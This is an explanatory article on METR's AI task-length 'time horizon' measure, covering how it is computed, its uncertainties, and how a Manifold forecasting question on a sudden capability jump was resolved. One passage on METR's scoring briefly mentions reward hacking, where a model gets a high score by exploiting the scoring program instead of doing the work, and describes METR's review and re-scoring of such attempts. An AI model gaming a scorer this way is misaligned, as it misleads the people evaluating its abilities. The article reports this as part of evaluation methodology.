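# The time between AI task-length thresholds: how to define and interpret a sudden jump

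## What does it mean for an AI to handle tasks of a given length?

One way to describe an AI system's ability is by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled human needs for them. A one-hour task takes a competent professional about an hour, however long the AI takes. This allows a simple forecast of how long it will take AI to go from completing tasks of length A, such as half an hour, to completing tasks of length B, such as a full working day. That interval is roughly how much warning the first milestone gives people who have to prepare for the more capable systems.

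A good model nearly always succeeds on short tasks and nearly always fails on very long ones. Over a broad range in between, the outcome varies from task to task, and even between attempts at the same task. Because there is no sharp cutoff, a forecaster needs a target success rate and a way of estimating the length at which a given model reaches it.

The best-known method comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed measuring a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model has an estimated 50% chance of success. A model with a time horizon of one hour should complete about half of the one-hour tasks it attempts, a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones.

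Human time gives a common unit that runs from seconds to days. Ordinary AI tests each have their own scale, and models tend to reach the top of it within a year or two, so scores from different tests can't be combined into one long record. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) also gives a reason to expect longer tasks to be harder, which is that AI agents (models that act through software tools) seem to fail more often at stringing many actions together than at single steps. On METR's tasks the relation is fairly tight, with the logarithm of human time explaining about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate (R² ≈ 0.8). But Kwa and colleagues note that tasks of equal length can still differ widely in how hard they are for a model.

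### The tasks

METR estimates time horizons on a fixed collection of tasks, its *task suite*. The first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research engineering. The other 66 were single steps of a few seconds each, which METR wrote so that models from before 2023 could succeed at some tasks.

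At the short end of the range, picking which of four file names belongs to a shell script takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a Python script that converts data files from one format to another, with only a few worked examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs about thirty times faster on a graphics processor takes eight hours.

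METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 and published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The description below applies to the first two suites, which most published time horizons are based on.

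Almost all the tasks in those suites belong to software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each comes with complete instructions and a program that scores the result, and each is meant to be one coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page updated with the organisation's latest measurements, gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems. Solving them all counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

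### How METR times humans

METR measures a task's length by timing paid professionals as they do it. They work in software, machine learning or security and have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. For the first suite of tasks, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

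The people are skilled but new to the particular project, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who had maintained the same code for years would often need much less time, so "a two-hour task" means one that takes two hours for a skilled person new to the project.

Several people usually attempt each task, and METR combines the successful times using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n times. For example, the geometric mean of 30, 60 and 120 minutes is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70. The geometric mean gives less weight to one person who took much longer than the others. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's two lead authors, estimated that using the ordinary average would make the times about 25% longer.

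Kwa excludes failed human attempts from the calculation because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. But someone who gives up after five hours provides some evidence that the task takes more than five hours, and ignoring that evidence makes tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%, while the estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This is mildly reassuring for measuring the time between two milestones. If a change of convention raises every time horizon by the same proportion and growth is steady, models reach A and B earlier by the same amount, so the time between them doesn't change.

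A more awkward problem is that METR has no usable human time for some tasks and has to rely on estimates. In the first suite, Kwa and colleagues had human times for 148 of 169 tasks and used researchers' estimates for the other 21 (12%). In the January 2026 suite, the share estimated was 29% of 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley.

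The estimates are also concentrated among the longest tasks. When METR (2026) released the larger suite, it reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A claim that a model has an eight-hour time horizon therefore depends heavily on informed guesses about how long people would take. If METR's staff consistently guess too high or too low on long tasks, the upper milestone moves while the lower one stays roughly where it is, which lengthens or shortens the time between them. Kwa's note for METR relays a version of this concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham, that a consistent error on the long tasks could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

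### From attempts to a time horizon

After assigning each task a length, METR runs the models on the tasks. It connects each model to a *scaffold*, a program that gives the model tools and feeds the results of its actions back to it. The model can then work on each task up to a limit on time and on the amount of text it may process. Since the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, METR runs it on every task several times, about eight in the original paper and six in more recent work.

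METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a graded score, it sets a pass mark that represents human performance. On the RE-Bench problems, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR's staff also review attempts that may involve *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, and re-score them if necessary.

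What METR has at this point is a long table of successes and failures, each with a human time beside it. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for the shortest tasks and falls towards zero for the longest. In the notation that Nguyen and Fithian use (with plain letters in place of their Greek ones) the curve is

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here t is the task length in minutes and p is the model's chance of success. The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. It is zero at a 50% chance, positive above that and negative below. The right-hand side is a straight line in the logarithm of task length, so every doubling of length lowers the log-odds by the same amount, b. The number a sets the height of the line. METR fits a and b separately for each model, choosing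 the pair that best fits its successes and failures, and gives less weight to tasks from large families of near-duplicates.

The time horizon follows directly. At a 50% chance of success the left-hand side is zero, so a = b · log₂(t), and solving for t gives

50% time horizon = 2^(a/b)

For the *80% time horizon*, the task length at which the model should succeed four times in five, the odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, which gives

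80% time horizon = 2^((a − 1.39)/b)

Take an invented model with a = 4.2 and b = 0.7. Its 50% time horizon is 2^(4.2/0.7) = 2^6 = 64 minutes. Its 80% time horizon is 2^(2.81/0.7), or roughly 2^4, which is about 16 minutes. The whole curve for this invented model looks like this:

| Task length | log₂ of the length in minutes | Log-odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 2.8 | 94% |
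| 16 minutes | 4 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes (a little over 4 hours) | 8 | −1.4 | 20% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 10 | −2.8 | 6% |

A model with a time horizon of about an hour can complete some tasks that take a person half a day, and it sometimes fails at tasks that take a few minutes. If its successor has the same b and an a of 4.9, the time horizon doubles to 128 minutes.

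The steepness of the curve also matters. A second invented model, with a = 8.4 and b = 1.4, has the same 50% time horizon as the first, 64 minutes, but its success rate falls more sharply with task length. Its 80% time horizon is about 32 minutes, twice the first model's. A forecaster who asks when AI will "manage" half-hour tasks can get different dates from the same data, depending on the success rate they require. For the real models in the original paper, Kwa and colleagues found 80% time horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

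A model's time horizon depends on the whole curve, so its success on five-minute and eight-hour tasks affects whether its time horizon comes out at 50 minutes or 70. An alternative is to take a *task-length band*, say all the tasks between 15 and 60 minutes, and count how many the model completes. This avoids having to assume, as the curve does, that success falls off in the same regular way at all lengths, but it uses only a fraction of the data, while the curve uses all of it.

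The 80% time horizon is less independent of the rest of the curve than it looks. In a note for METR, Kwa points out that two parameters per model are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. If a new model improves mainly on very long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% time horizon even though the model has got no worse at anything. He would prefer a more flexible curve, but says METR has too few tasks to support one with many more parameters.

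Time horizons at higher success rates are harder to measure. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model would have a 99% time horizon of zero.

A 50% chance of success at a given task length could mean that a model has even odds on every task of that length, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first suite. According to METR's web page, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remaining third. Retrying would therefore fix some of the failures, but many would persist however often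 the model tried.

### Not the time an AI can work unattended

People often mistake the time horizon for the length of time an AI can work on its own, because of its name. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes on the first suite, and a reader could easily conclude that the model can be left alone for nearly five hours and will finish the work.

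Kwa listed this misreading first among his corrections in the January 2026 note for METR. The time horizon, he wrote, is the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Its hours are therefore always hours of human work. "Serial" means that one person works through the steps in order, rather than a team splitting up the job.

According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would use trial and error, and partly because they have less to look up. At five times human speed, an agent would take one hour to finish a task that takes a person five hours. METR does not publish exact running times because they depend heavily on which company's servers run the model and how.

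The time an AI spends on a task does not enter into the calculation of its time horizon. In the dataset that Nguyen and Fithian describe, each row records which AI made the attempt, which task and run it was, whether it succeeded and how long the task takes a human, but not how long the AI took. A model could become ten times slower and keep the same time horizon, provided that it still finished within METR's limits. Similarly, an agent that spends ten hours combing through documents has not shown a ten-hour time horizon, because the horizon is based on how long the work takes a human, not how long the agent runs.

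### Doubling times and forecasting questions

A *threshold* is a time horizon chosen as a milestone, such as 2 hours. Its *crossing date* is the date assigned to the first model whose time horizon reaches it. The *gap* between two thresholds is the time from the lower one's crossing date to the higher one's. The forecast about lengths A and B is therefore a forecast of a gap.

The *doubling time* is how long the best time horizon takes to double. METR estimates it by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the models' time horizons against their release dates. In its original paper, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months, and its later estimates for recent models are shorter.

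A *forecasting question* is a question about a future event or quantity, with written criteria for deciding the answer. Forecasters answer with a probability, a number or a date. The *resolution* is the final answer under those criteria. For a question about the time between two task-length thresholds, the criteria must specify the thresholds, the success rate, whose measurements to use, and how to date each crossing.

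## How was one forecasting question on a sudden jump settled?

Jacob Pfau, a PhD student at New York University who works on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, posted *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)* on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. He asked whether, once an AI achieves more than 50% on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, it will take less than a year for an AI to achieve more than 50% on tasks of 1 to 4 hours.

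In September 2025 Pfau ruled that the answer was YES. To do so, he had to replace the two bands with thresholds, which he chose after the results were in.

### The question as Pfau wrote it

Pfau must have finished writing the question on or after 13 August 2024, because its background section links to an OpenAI post from that date. He describes the state of AI "as of mid-2024", so he probably wrote it soon afterwards. If so, neither of the two models he later based his ruling on had been released yet.

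He claimed as background that models were often far more efficient than people at tasks under 15 minutes but highly inconsistent on longer ones. The OpenAI post, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), describes a test of 500 real bug reports and similar requests from open-source Python projects. For each one, a model has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, solved 33.2% of them with the best of the scaffolds OpenAI tried.

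According to the post, the question's bands probably came from time estimates collected by OpenAI. OpenAI asked software developers to estimate how long each fix would take, then sorted the tasks into four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to 1 hour, 1 to 4 hours, and over 4 hours. Pfau's two bands are the middle two. When tasks are sorted this way, anyone can calculate a model's success rate in each band and see when it passes 50%.

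His rules on evidence were loose. By default he would rely on reports from OpenAI, METR or other large AI organisations. If outsiders reached a threshold first with their own scaffold, he would accept their result if he was more than 90% confident it was accurate. The tasks didn't have to come from SWE-bench or METR, and a gap of less than a year on either assistant tasks or coding tasks was enough for YES.

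This made YES easier to reach than readers might expect from the headline question, because one acceptable set of results with a short gap could be enough, while NO required a long gap in every acceptable set. With more tests and scaffolds, at least one is more likely to produce a short gap by chance. Pfau also didn't specify whether both crossings had to come from the same set of tasks. If they didn't, someone could pair a late crossing of the lower band on a hard test with an early crossing of the upper band on an easy one.

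Pfau invited suggestions on the criteria for a month, after which he would try to keep revisions minimal. He was going to judge the question himself, and he promised not to bet on it.

Very few other people bet on it either. According to Manifold, seven people traded a total of Ṁ866 in mana, the site's play money, which is less than the Ṁ1,000 a new user starts with. One or two people can set the price in a market this small, so the price is weak evidence of what forecasters in general expected.

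The price would also have reflected uncertainty about both AI progress and how Pfau would interpret his own question. He was aware of the general problem. In a forum comment, he guessed that fewer than 5% of questions on Polymarket, a larger betting site, end in dispute, and said that AI questions on Manifold and Metaculus do "a lot worse".

### Turning a band into a threshold

When Pfau settled the question, he explained to the traders that METR was reporting a single time horizon for each model. A time horizon of 40 minutes, for example, does not directly give the share of 15-to-60-minute tasks that a model completes. Someone could have calculated that share from METR's public data on individual attempts, but Pfau converted his question to METR's measure instead.

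He replaced each band with the geometric mean of its two ends:

lower threshold = √(15 × 60) = √900 = 30 minutes

upper threshold = √(60 × 240) = √14,400 = 120 minutes

This is a sensible conversion because METR's success curve measures task length in doublings, and 30 minutes is one doubling above 15 minutes and one below 60. A hypothetical model with a time horizon of 30 minutes and a curve of steepness b = 0.7 would succeed on 67% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of 30-minute tasks and 33% of 60-minute tasks. If the tasks are spread evenly across the band on a logarithmic scale, the higher success on shorter tasks offsets the lower success on longer ones, and the average is exactly 50%. A longer time horizon puts the average above 50%, as the original question required.

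Kwa and colleagues had already used geometric means when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, where each task comes with a range of times instead of a measured time. They got 30 and 120 minutes for the same two bands.

On 2 September 2025 Pfau set out the revised rule. The answer would be YES if less than a year passed between the first model with a time horizon of at least 30 minutes and the first with a time horizon of at least 2 hours.

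For the first crossing, Pfau used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of 29 minutes. (Anthropic had released an older model under the same name in June.) For the second, he used GPT-5, which METR measured at over 2 hours in August 2025. From 22 October 2024 to 7 August 2025 is 289 days. Pfau said he would soon rule YES unless someone objected, and asked any objector to propose a better method. The question resolved YES the next day, 3 September.

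### Does the ruling hold up?

The settlement has an obvious flaw, because Pfau required at least 30 minutes but accepted the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 29. The unrounded figure from Kwa and colleagues is 28.98 minutes, so the model missed the threshold by about a minute.

The next model to reach 30 minutes was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024, with a time horizon of 39 minutes. The gap from o1 to GPT-5 is 245 days. Pfau's rounding made the gap 44 days longer than it would have been under his own rule, but the answer is YES either way.

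The choice of geometric means matters more, because a forecaster could have turned the bands into thresholds in other ways. One is to use the lower edge of each band, 15 and 60 minutes. This is lenient, since a model with a 15-minute time horizon has even odds on the shortest tasks in the lower band and worse odds on the rest. Using the upper edges, 60 and 240 minutes, is strict, since a model that reaches the upper edge has at least even odds at every length in the band, so its average is well above 50%. A forecaster could also use the ordinary average of each band's edges, 37.5 and 150 minutes.

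The table below shows the gap recomputed for each choice. It uses METR's central estimates on its first task suite (TH1.0), which was current when Pfau ruled; some of the dates differ on later suites. The time horizons for o1 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from Kwa and colleagues, and the others come from METR's January 2026 list. Each crossing date is the release date of the model that crossed the threshold.

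| How the bands become thresholds | First model to reach the lower threshold | First model to reach the upper threshold | Gap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower edges: 15 and 60 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old), 18 minutes, 20 June 2024 | o3, 94 minutes, 16 April 2025 | 300 days | YES |
| Geometric means, with 29 minutes accepted as 30 (Pfau's ruling) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), 29 minutes, 22 October 2024 | GPT-5, 138 minutes, 7 August 2025 | 289 days | YES |
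| Geometric means, applied strictly: 30 and 120 minutes | o1, 39 minutes, 5 December 2024 | GPT-5, 138 minutes, 7 August 2025 | 245 days | YES |
| Ordinary averages: 37.5 and 150 minutes | o1, 39 minutes, 5 December 2024 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 173 minutes, 19 November 2025 | 349 days | YES |
| Upper edges: 60 and 240 minutes | o3, 94 minutes, 16 April 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 289 minutes, 24 November 2025 | 222 days | YES |

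The answer is YES in every row, but the gaps differ by more than four months, even though the upper threshold is always four times the lower one (two doublings). Much of this difference comes from where the thresholds fall between releases. With ordinary averages, o1 clears the lower threshold by less than two minutes, so the gap starts early. GPT-5 misses the upper threshold by 12 minutes, and the next model that METR measured above that threshold came out more than three months later, so the answer is YES by only 16 days.

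Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, also fell just short of a threshold, with a time horizon of 56 minutes rather than an hour. Rounding it up, as Pfau did with the 29 minutes, would give a gap of 249 days for the lower edges and 273 for the upper edges, both still under a year.

The choice also affects when the question could have been settled. In early September 2025, METR had not measured any model at 150 minutes, let alone 240. Pfau would have had to wait until November with ordinary averages, when METR published its figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or until December with upper edges, when METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its web page.

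The same time horizons can give a NO if the two bands are treated differently. Measuring from the bottom of the lower band (15 minutes) to the top of the upper band (240 minutes) gives a gap of 522 days, but it covers a sixteenfold increase in time horizon. Measuring from the top of the lower band to the bottom of the upper band always gives a gap of zero, because both are 60 minutes. Neither seems a fair reading of a question that used the same wording for both bands.

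### Average success within each band

Read most literally, the original question is about the first model whose average success rate over all the tasks in a band is above 50%. This reading doesn't involve time horizons. The closest published figures are in *SWE-bench Verified*, a table from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. The table breaks down the results of 88 model and scaffold combinations by the test's four ranges of estimated human time.

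GPT-5, the model that settled the question on time horizons, solved 65% of the 15-to-60-minute tasks in the Vals AI table but only 26% of the 1-to-4-hour tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex appears to be the earliest release in the table to pass 50% on the longer tasks, with 55%. It was released on 5 February 2026, six months after GPT-5.

On these figures, the answer is YES only if the first model to pass 50% on the shorter band came out after 5 February 2025. The earliest such model in Vals AI's table is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which scored 52%. That would make the gap about seven months. But the table leaves out most of the leading models from before mid-2025, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so another model may well have passed 50% earlier.

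There is some evidence that o1 completed more than half of the 15-to-60-minute tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues used results from the SWE-bench project's repository to estimate o1's time horizon on the benchmark at 51 minutes, and a model with that time horizon should complete more than half of those tasks. If o1 did so on its release in December 2024, the gap to GPT-5.3-Codex is 427 days and the answer is NO.

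This comparison is shaky, however, because it mixes scaffolds. Vals AI ran nearly all its models on a minimal scaffold whose only tool was a command line, and it acknowledges that a better scaffold may be possible for a given model. With one, some model might have passed 50% on the longer band before February 2026. The gap on SWE-bench Verified may have been longer than a year, but these figures aren't enough to tell.

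The two methods can give different dates partly because a band average depends on which tasks are in the band. If most of the 1-to-4-hour tasks take close to four hours, a model with a two-hour time horizon will fail more than half of them. The geometric mean matches the band average only if the tasks are evenly spread and success follows METR's curve.

The human times also mean different things. OpenAI's annotators estimated how long a fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, whereas METR mostly times people who are new to the project. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks that the annotators had labelled as under 15 minutes. Two tasks labelled as 1 to 4 hours each took between two and three hours, which matches their label. Six tasks are too few to correct the labels with, but a task labelled as 15 to 60 minutes on SWE-bench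 Verified clearly won't always fall in that range when timed METR's way.

Chance also plays a larger part because few of the tasks are long. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, about 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are fixes that take under an hour. Vals AI's table has only 42 tasks in the 1-to-4-hour band, so each one is worth 2.4 percentage points. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 55% by solving 23 of them. If it had failed two of those, it would have scored exactly 50%, and Pfau's question required more than 50%.

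On METR's own tasks, the band average might have been consistent with the ruling. METR reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long and never solved another third, so its average success rate on them was somewhere between about 33% and 67%. That range is compatible with a crossing in August 2025 but too wide to establish one.

Even a clear NO on SWE-bench Verified would not have changed the ruling, because under Pfau's rules a gap of less than a year on one acceptable set of tasks was enough. METR's time horizons met that condition with any of the conversions in the table.

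## Where should the two thresholds be set?

Pfau's thresholds were 30 minutes and 2 hours. How long AI should take to get from the first to the second depends on their ratio, which is four, and the 90-minute difference between them is a poor guide.

If the best time horizon doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to go from 30 minutes to 1 hour as from 1 hour to 2 hours, or from 8 hours to 16. The expected gap between a lower threshold A and an upper threshold B is

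gap = doubling time × log₂(B/A)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the thresholds. For 30 minutes and 2 hours, it is log₂(4) = 2. Adding the same 90 minutes to an 8-hour time horizon takes only about a quarter of a doubling, so it should happen about eight times as fast.

The formula also converts a time limit into a maximum doubling time. Two doublings fit into 365 days only if each takes less than 182.5 days, so a YES bet in Pfau's market was a bet on a doubling time under about 183 days. The long-run trend is close to that limit. Kwa's note for METR (2026) gives it as one doubling every six to seven months, which implies a gap of 12 to 14 months. Recent models have improved faster. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether coding agents will lead companies to build software instead of buying it, estimates a doubling time of 129 days since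 2023, which implies a gap of 258 days.

### How far apart should they be?

If the ratio between the two thresholds is small, a single release can cross both. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, was twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. Opus 4.6 would therefore have been the first model to cross thresholds of both 7 and 11 hours. The gap between the crossing dates would have been zero, and we could not learn anything about the trend from it.

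Measurement error causes a similar problem. According to Kwa, METR's error bars have historically extended about a factor of 2 in each direction. Taken alone, error bars that wide mean that a model measured at 30 minutes and another measured at 2 hours could both have a true time horizon of one hour. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than that, because models tend to struggle with the same tasks and the shared errors cancel out. Even so, Kwa sees little sense in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

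Some errors affect one model much more than the others. In a note for METR (2026), *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Alexander Barry recalculated the time horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. Most models' time horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from removing a few public RE-Bench problems on which the model had done very well, and Barry saw no sign that it had cheated.

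That 40% is about three-quarters of a doubling, or 95 days of progress at 129 days per doubling. An error that large would distort a gap of one doubling, which should last 129 days, much more than a gap of five doublings, which should last 645.

A wider ratio between the two thresholds makes the time between them a better measure of the underlying trend, because any single release or error has less effect on it. But it also makes sudden changes harder to detect. A two-year gap can include six months of very fast progress and eighteen months of slow progress, and a forecaster who looks only at the total will miss the jump.

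The upper threshold must also be within the range the task suite can measure. METR's January 2026 suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR warns on its web page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. The much longer tasks in the November 2026 update should raise that limit.

With a lower threshold of 30 minutes, a limit of 16 hours leaves room for five doublings at most. An upper threshold of 4 or 8 hours seems a reasonable compromise for that suite, because the gap spans three or four doublings and ends at least one doubling below the limit. Estimates in this range are still uncertain. METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the first suite had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

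### Round numbers and working time

Nothing in particular changes when an AI's time horizon reaches 2 hours, so a forecaster might prefer thresholds that match familiar amounts of work, such as a working day (8 hours), week (40 hours), month (about 167 hours) or year (about 2,000 hours). Kwa and colleagues chose the month for their best-known forecast, which extended the long-run trend and reached that threshold in about 2030.

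These units are unevenly spaced, so a one-year limit demands different speeds from different pairs.

| Thresholds | Ratio | Doublings | The gap is under a year if the doubling time is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes and 2 hours | 4 | 2 | 183 days |
| 30 minutes and 8 hours (a day) | 16 | 4 | 91 days |
| 8 hours and 40 hours (a week) | 5 | 2.3 | 157 days |
| 40 hours and 167 hours (a month) | 4.2 | 2.1 | 177 days |
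| 167 hours and 2,000 hours (a year) | 12 | 3.6 | 102 days |

At a steady doubling time of 129 days, AI would go from day-long to week-long tasks in 10 months and from week-long to month-long tasks in about 9. Going from month-long to year-long tasks would then take 15 months, and a reader could mistake this for a slowdown.

The question's author should also specify working hours. Reading "a one-day task" as 24 hours instead of 8 raises the threshold by 1.6 doublings, or about 290 days at 183 days per doubling.

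Longer units are also less meaningful than they look. All of METR's tasks in the first two suites are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration, as Kwa points out. He asks whether a three-year time horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone on a three-year project given the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job with no feedback. METR had no tasks that involved going back and forth with a person, so its data couldn't distinguish the two. A working day is probably the best of the familiar units for now, because one person can plausibly finish a day's task alone.

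### Are equal ratios equal advances?

The calculations above assume that every doubling is an equal step, as METR's success curve does. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by reanalysing METR's results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks in the January 2026 suite.

They took as their baseline a version of METR's formula in which all the AIs share one slope, b. Barry had found that this version predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's usual method of fitting a slope to each model. Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f:

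ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a − b · f(log₂(t))

Here a is the AI's ability, and f converts the human time for a task into its difficulty for AI. They made f a *spline*, a smooth curve built from several joined pieces, and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer. If METR's assumption were correct, the fitted f would be a straight line. Barry had also tried splines, but he fitted a separate one to each AI and got no improvement. A single curve shared by all the AIs can be fitted to far more data.

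Their other model draws on *item-response theory*, a set of methods from educational testing that estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from who answered what correctly. Here the AIs are the students and the tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty is the value that f predicts from its length, plus an adjustment shared by closely related tasks and another for the task itself, so one 20-minute task can be much harder than another. The model also gives less weight to repeated runs because they are partly redundant. An AI's runs on a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

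A more flexible curve always fits the data it was built from at least as well as the simpler curve it extends, so Nguyen and Fithian tested the models' predictions on tasks that weren't used to fit them. They split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group using models fitted to the other four. They used four scores, including one aimed at the 50% time horizon and one at the 80% horizon, and weighted the tasks in three ways. Both new models beat the baseline on all 12 combinations. Much of the gain came from AIs with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs the evidence was too weak to establish an improvement. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

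The fitted curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 25-minute task in METR's suite is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty outside the flat stretch but only a fifth of a unit inside it, and that the best AI gains one unit of ability every six months. A tenfold increase in task length is about 3.3 doublings. Going from 3 to 30 minutes, inside the flat stretch, then requires a gain of about 0.7 units and takes four months, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires 3.3 units and takes 20 months.

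A threshold of 30 minutes is therefore awkward, because it is at the top of the flat stretch. With the same invented numbers, the time horizon quadruples from 7.5 to 30 minutes in under two and a half months, then takes a year to quadruple again to 2 hours. A forecaster who expected progress beyond 30 minutes to be as fast as progress up to it would be far too optimistic.

This warning applies less to METR's published figures than it might seem. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's time horizons for the leading AIs with their own estimates of the same AIs' ability, before any conversion into minutes. After rescaling, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line apparently smooths over the flat stretch and tracks ability quite evenly. Equal ratios between METR's time horizons may therefore represent roughly equal advances in ability, but an AI with a published time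 horizon of 10 minutes may not have a success rate close to 50% on 10-minute tasks.

Pfau settled his question using METR's figures, so the flat stretch probably did little to distort his gap. The flat stretch matters more for someone who counts successes within task-length bands. Several bands between 2 and 30 minutes could pass 50% at almost the same time, which would look like a sudden jump even if ability was rising steadily.

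The line may not stay straight beyond the lengths METR has tested. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why new, longer tasks should follow the same pattern, and they sketch a hypothetical curve with more flat and steep stretches beyond one day. If tasks of 20 to 80 hours turned out to be about equally hard for AI, models would be able to do the longest soon after the shortest, and the time between the one-day and one-week thresholds would be short. If difficulty rose steeply over that range, the same gap could last for years even if AI ability kept improving at the same rate.

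### 50% or 80% success?

The other choice is how often a model must succeed. A model succeeds more often on shorter tasks, and the slope of its success curve, b, determines how much shorter tasks must be to raise its success rate from 50% to 80%. With b = 0.7, the 80% time horizon is about a quarter of the 50% one.

If every model had the same slope, the 80% time horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% one. Both would double at the same rate, so under steady growth the time between any two thresholds would be the same for both, but the 80% time horizon would cross them later. With a factor of 4 between them, the 80% time horizon reaches 30 minutes when the 50% time horizon reaches 2 hours, so an 80% version of Pfau's question would start at about the point where his ended.

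The figures available in 2025 didn't look like that. The values below are for METR's first suite. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes those for the two OpenAI models, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* quotes Anthropic's.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
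| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

In the seven months from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% time horizon more than tripled, while the 80% time horizon rose by about a third. A forecaster who required 80% success would have seen far slower progress and a much longer gap between the two task-length thresholds.

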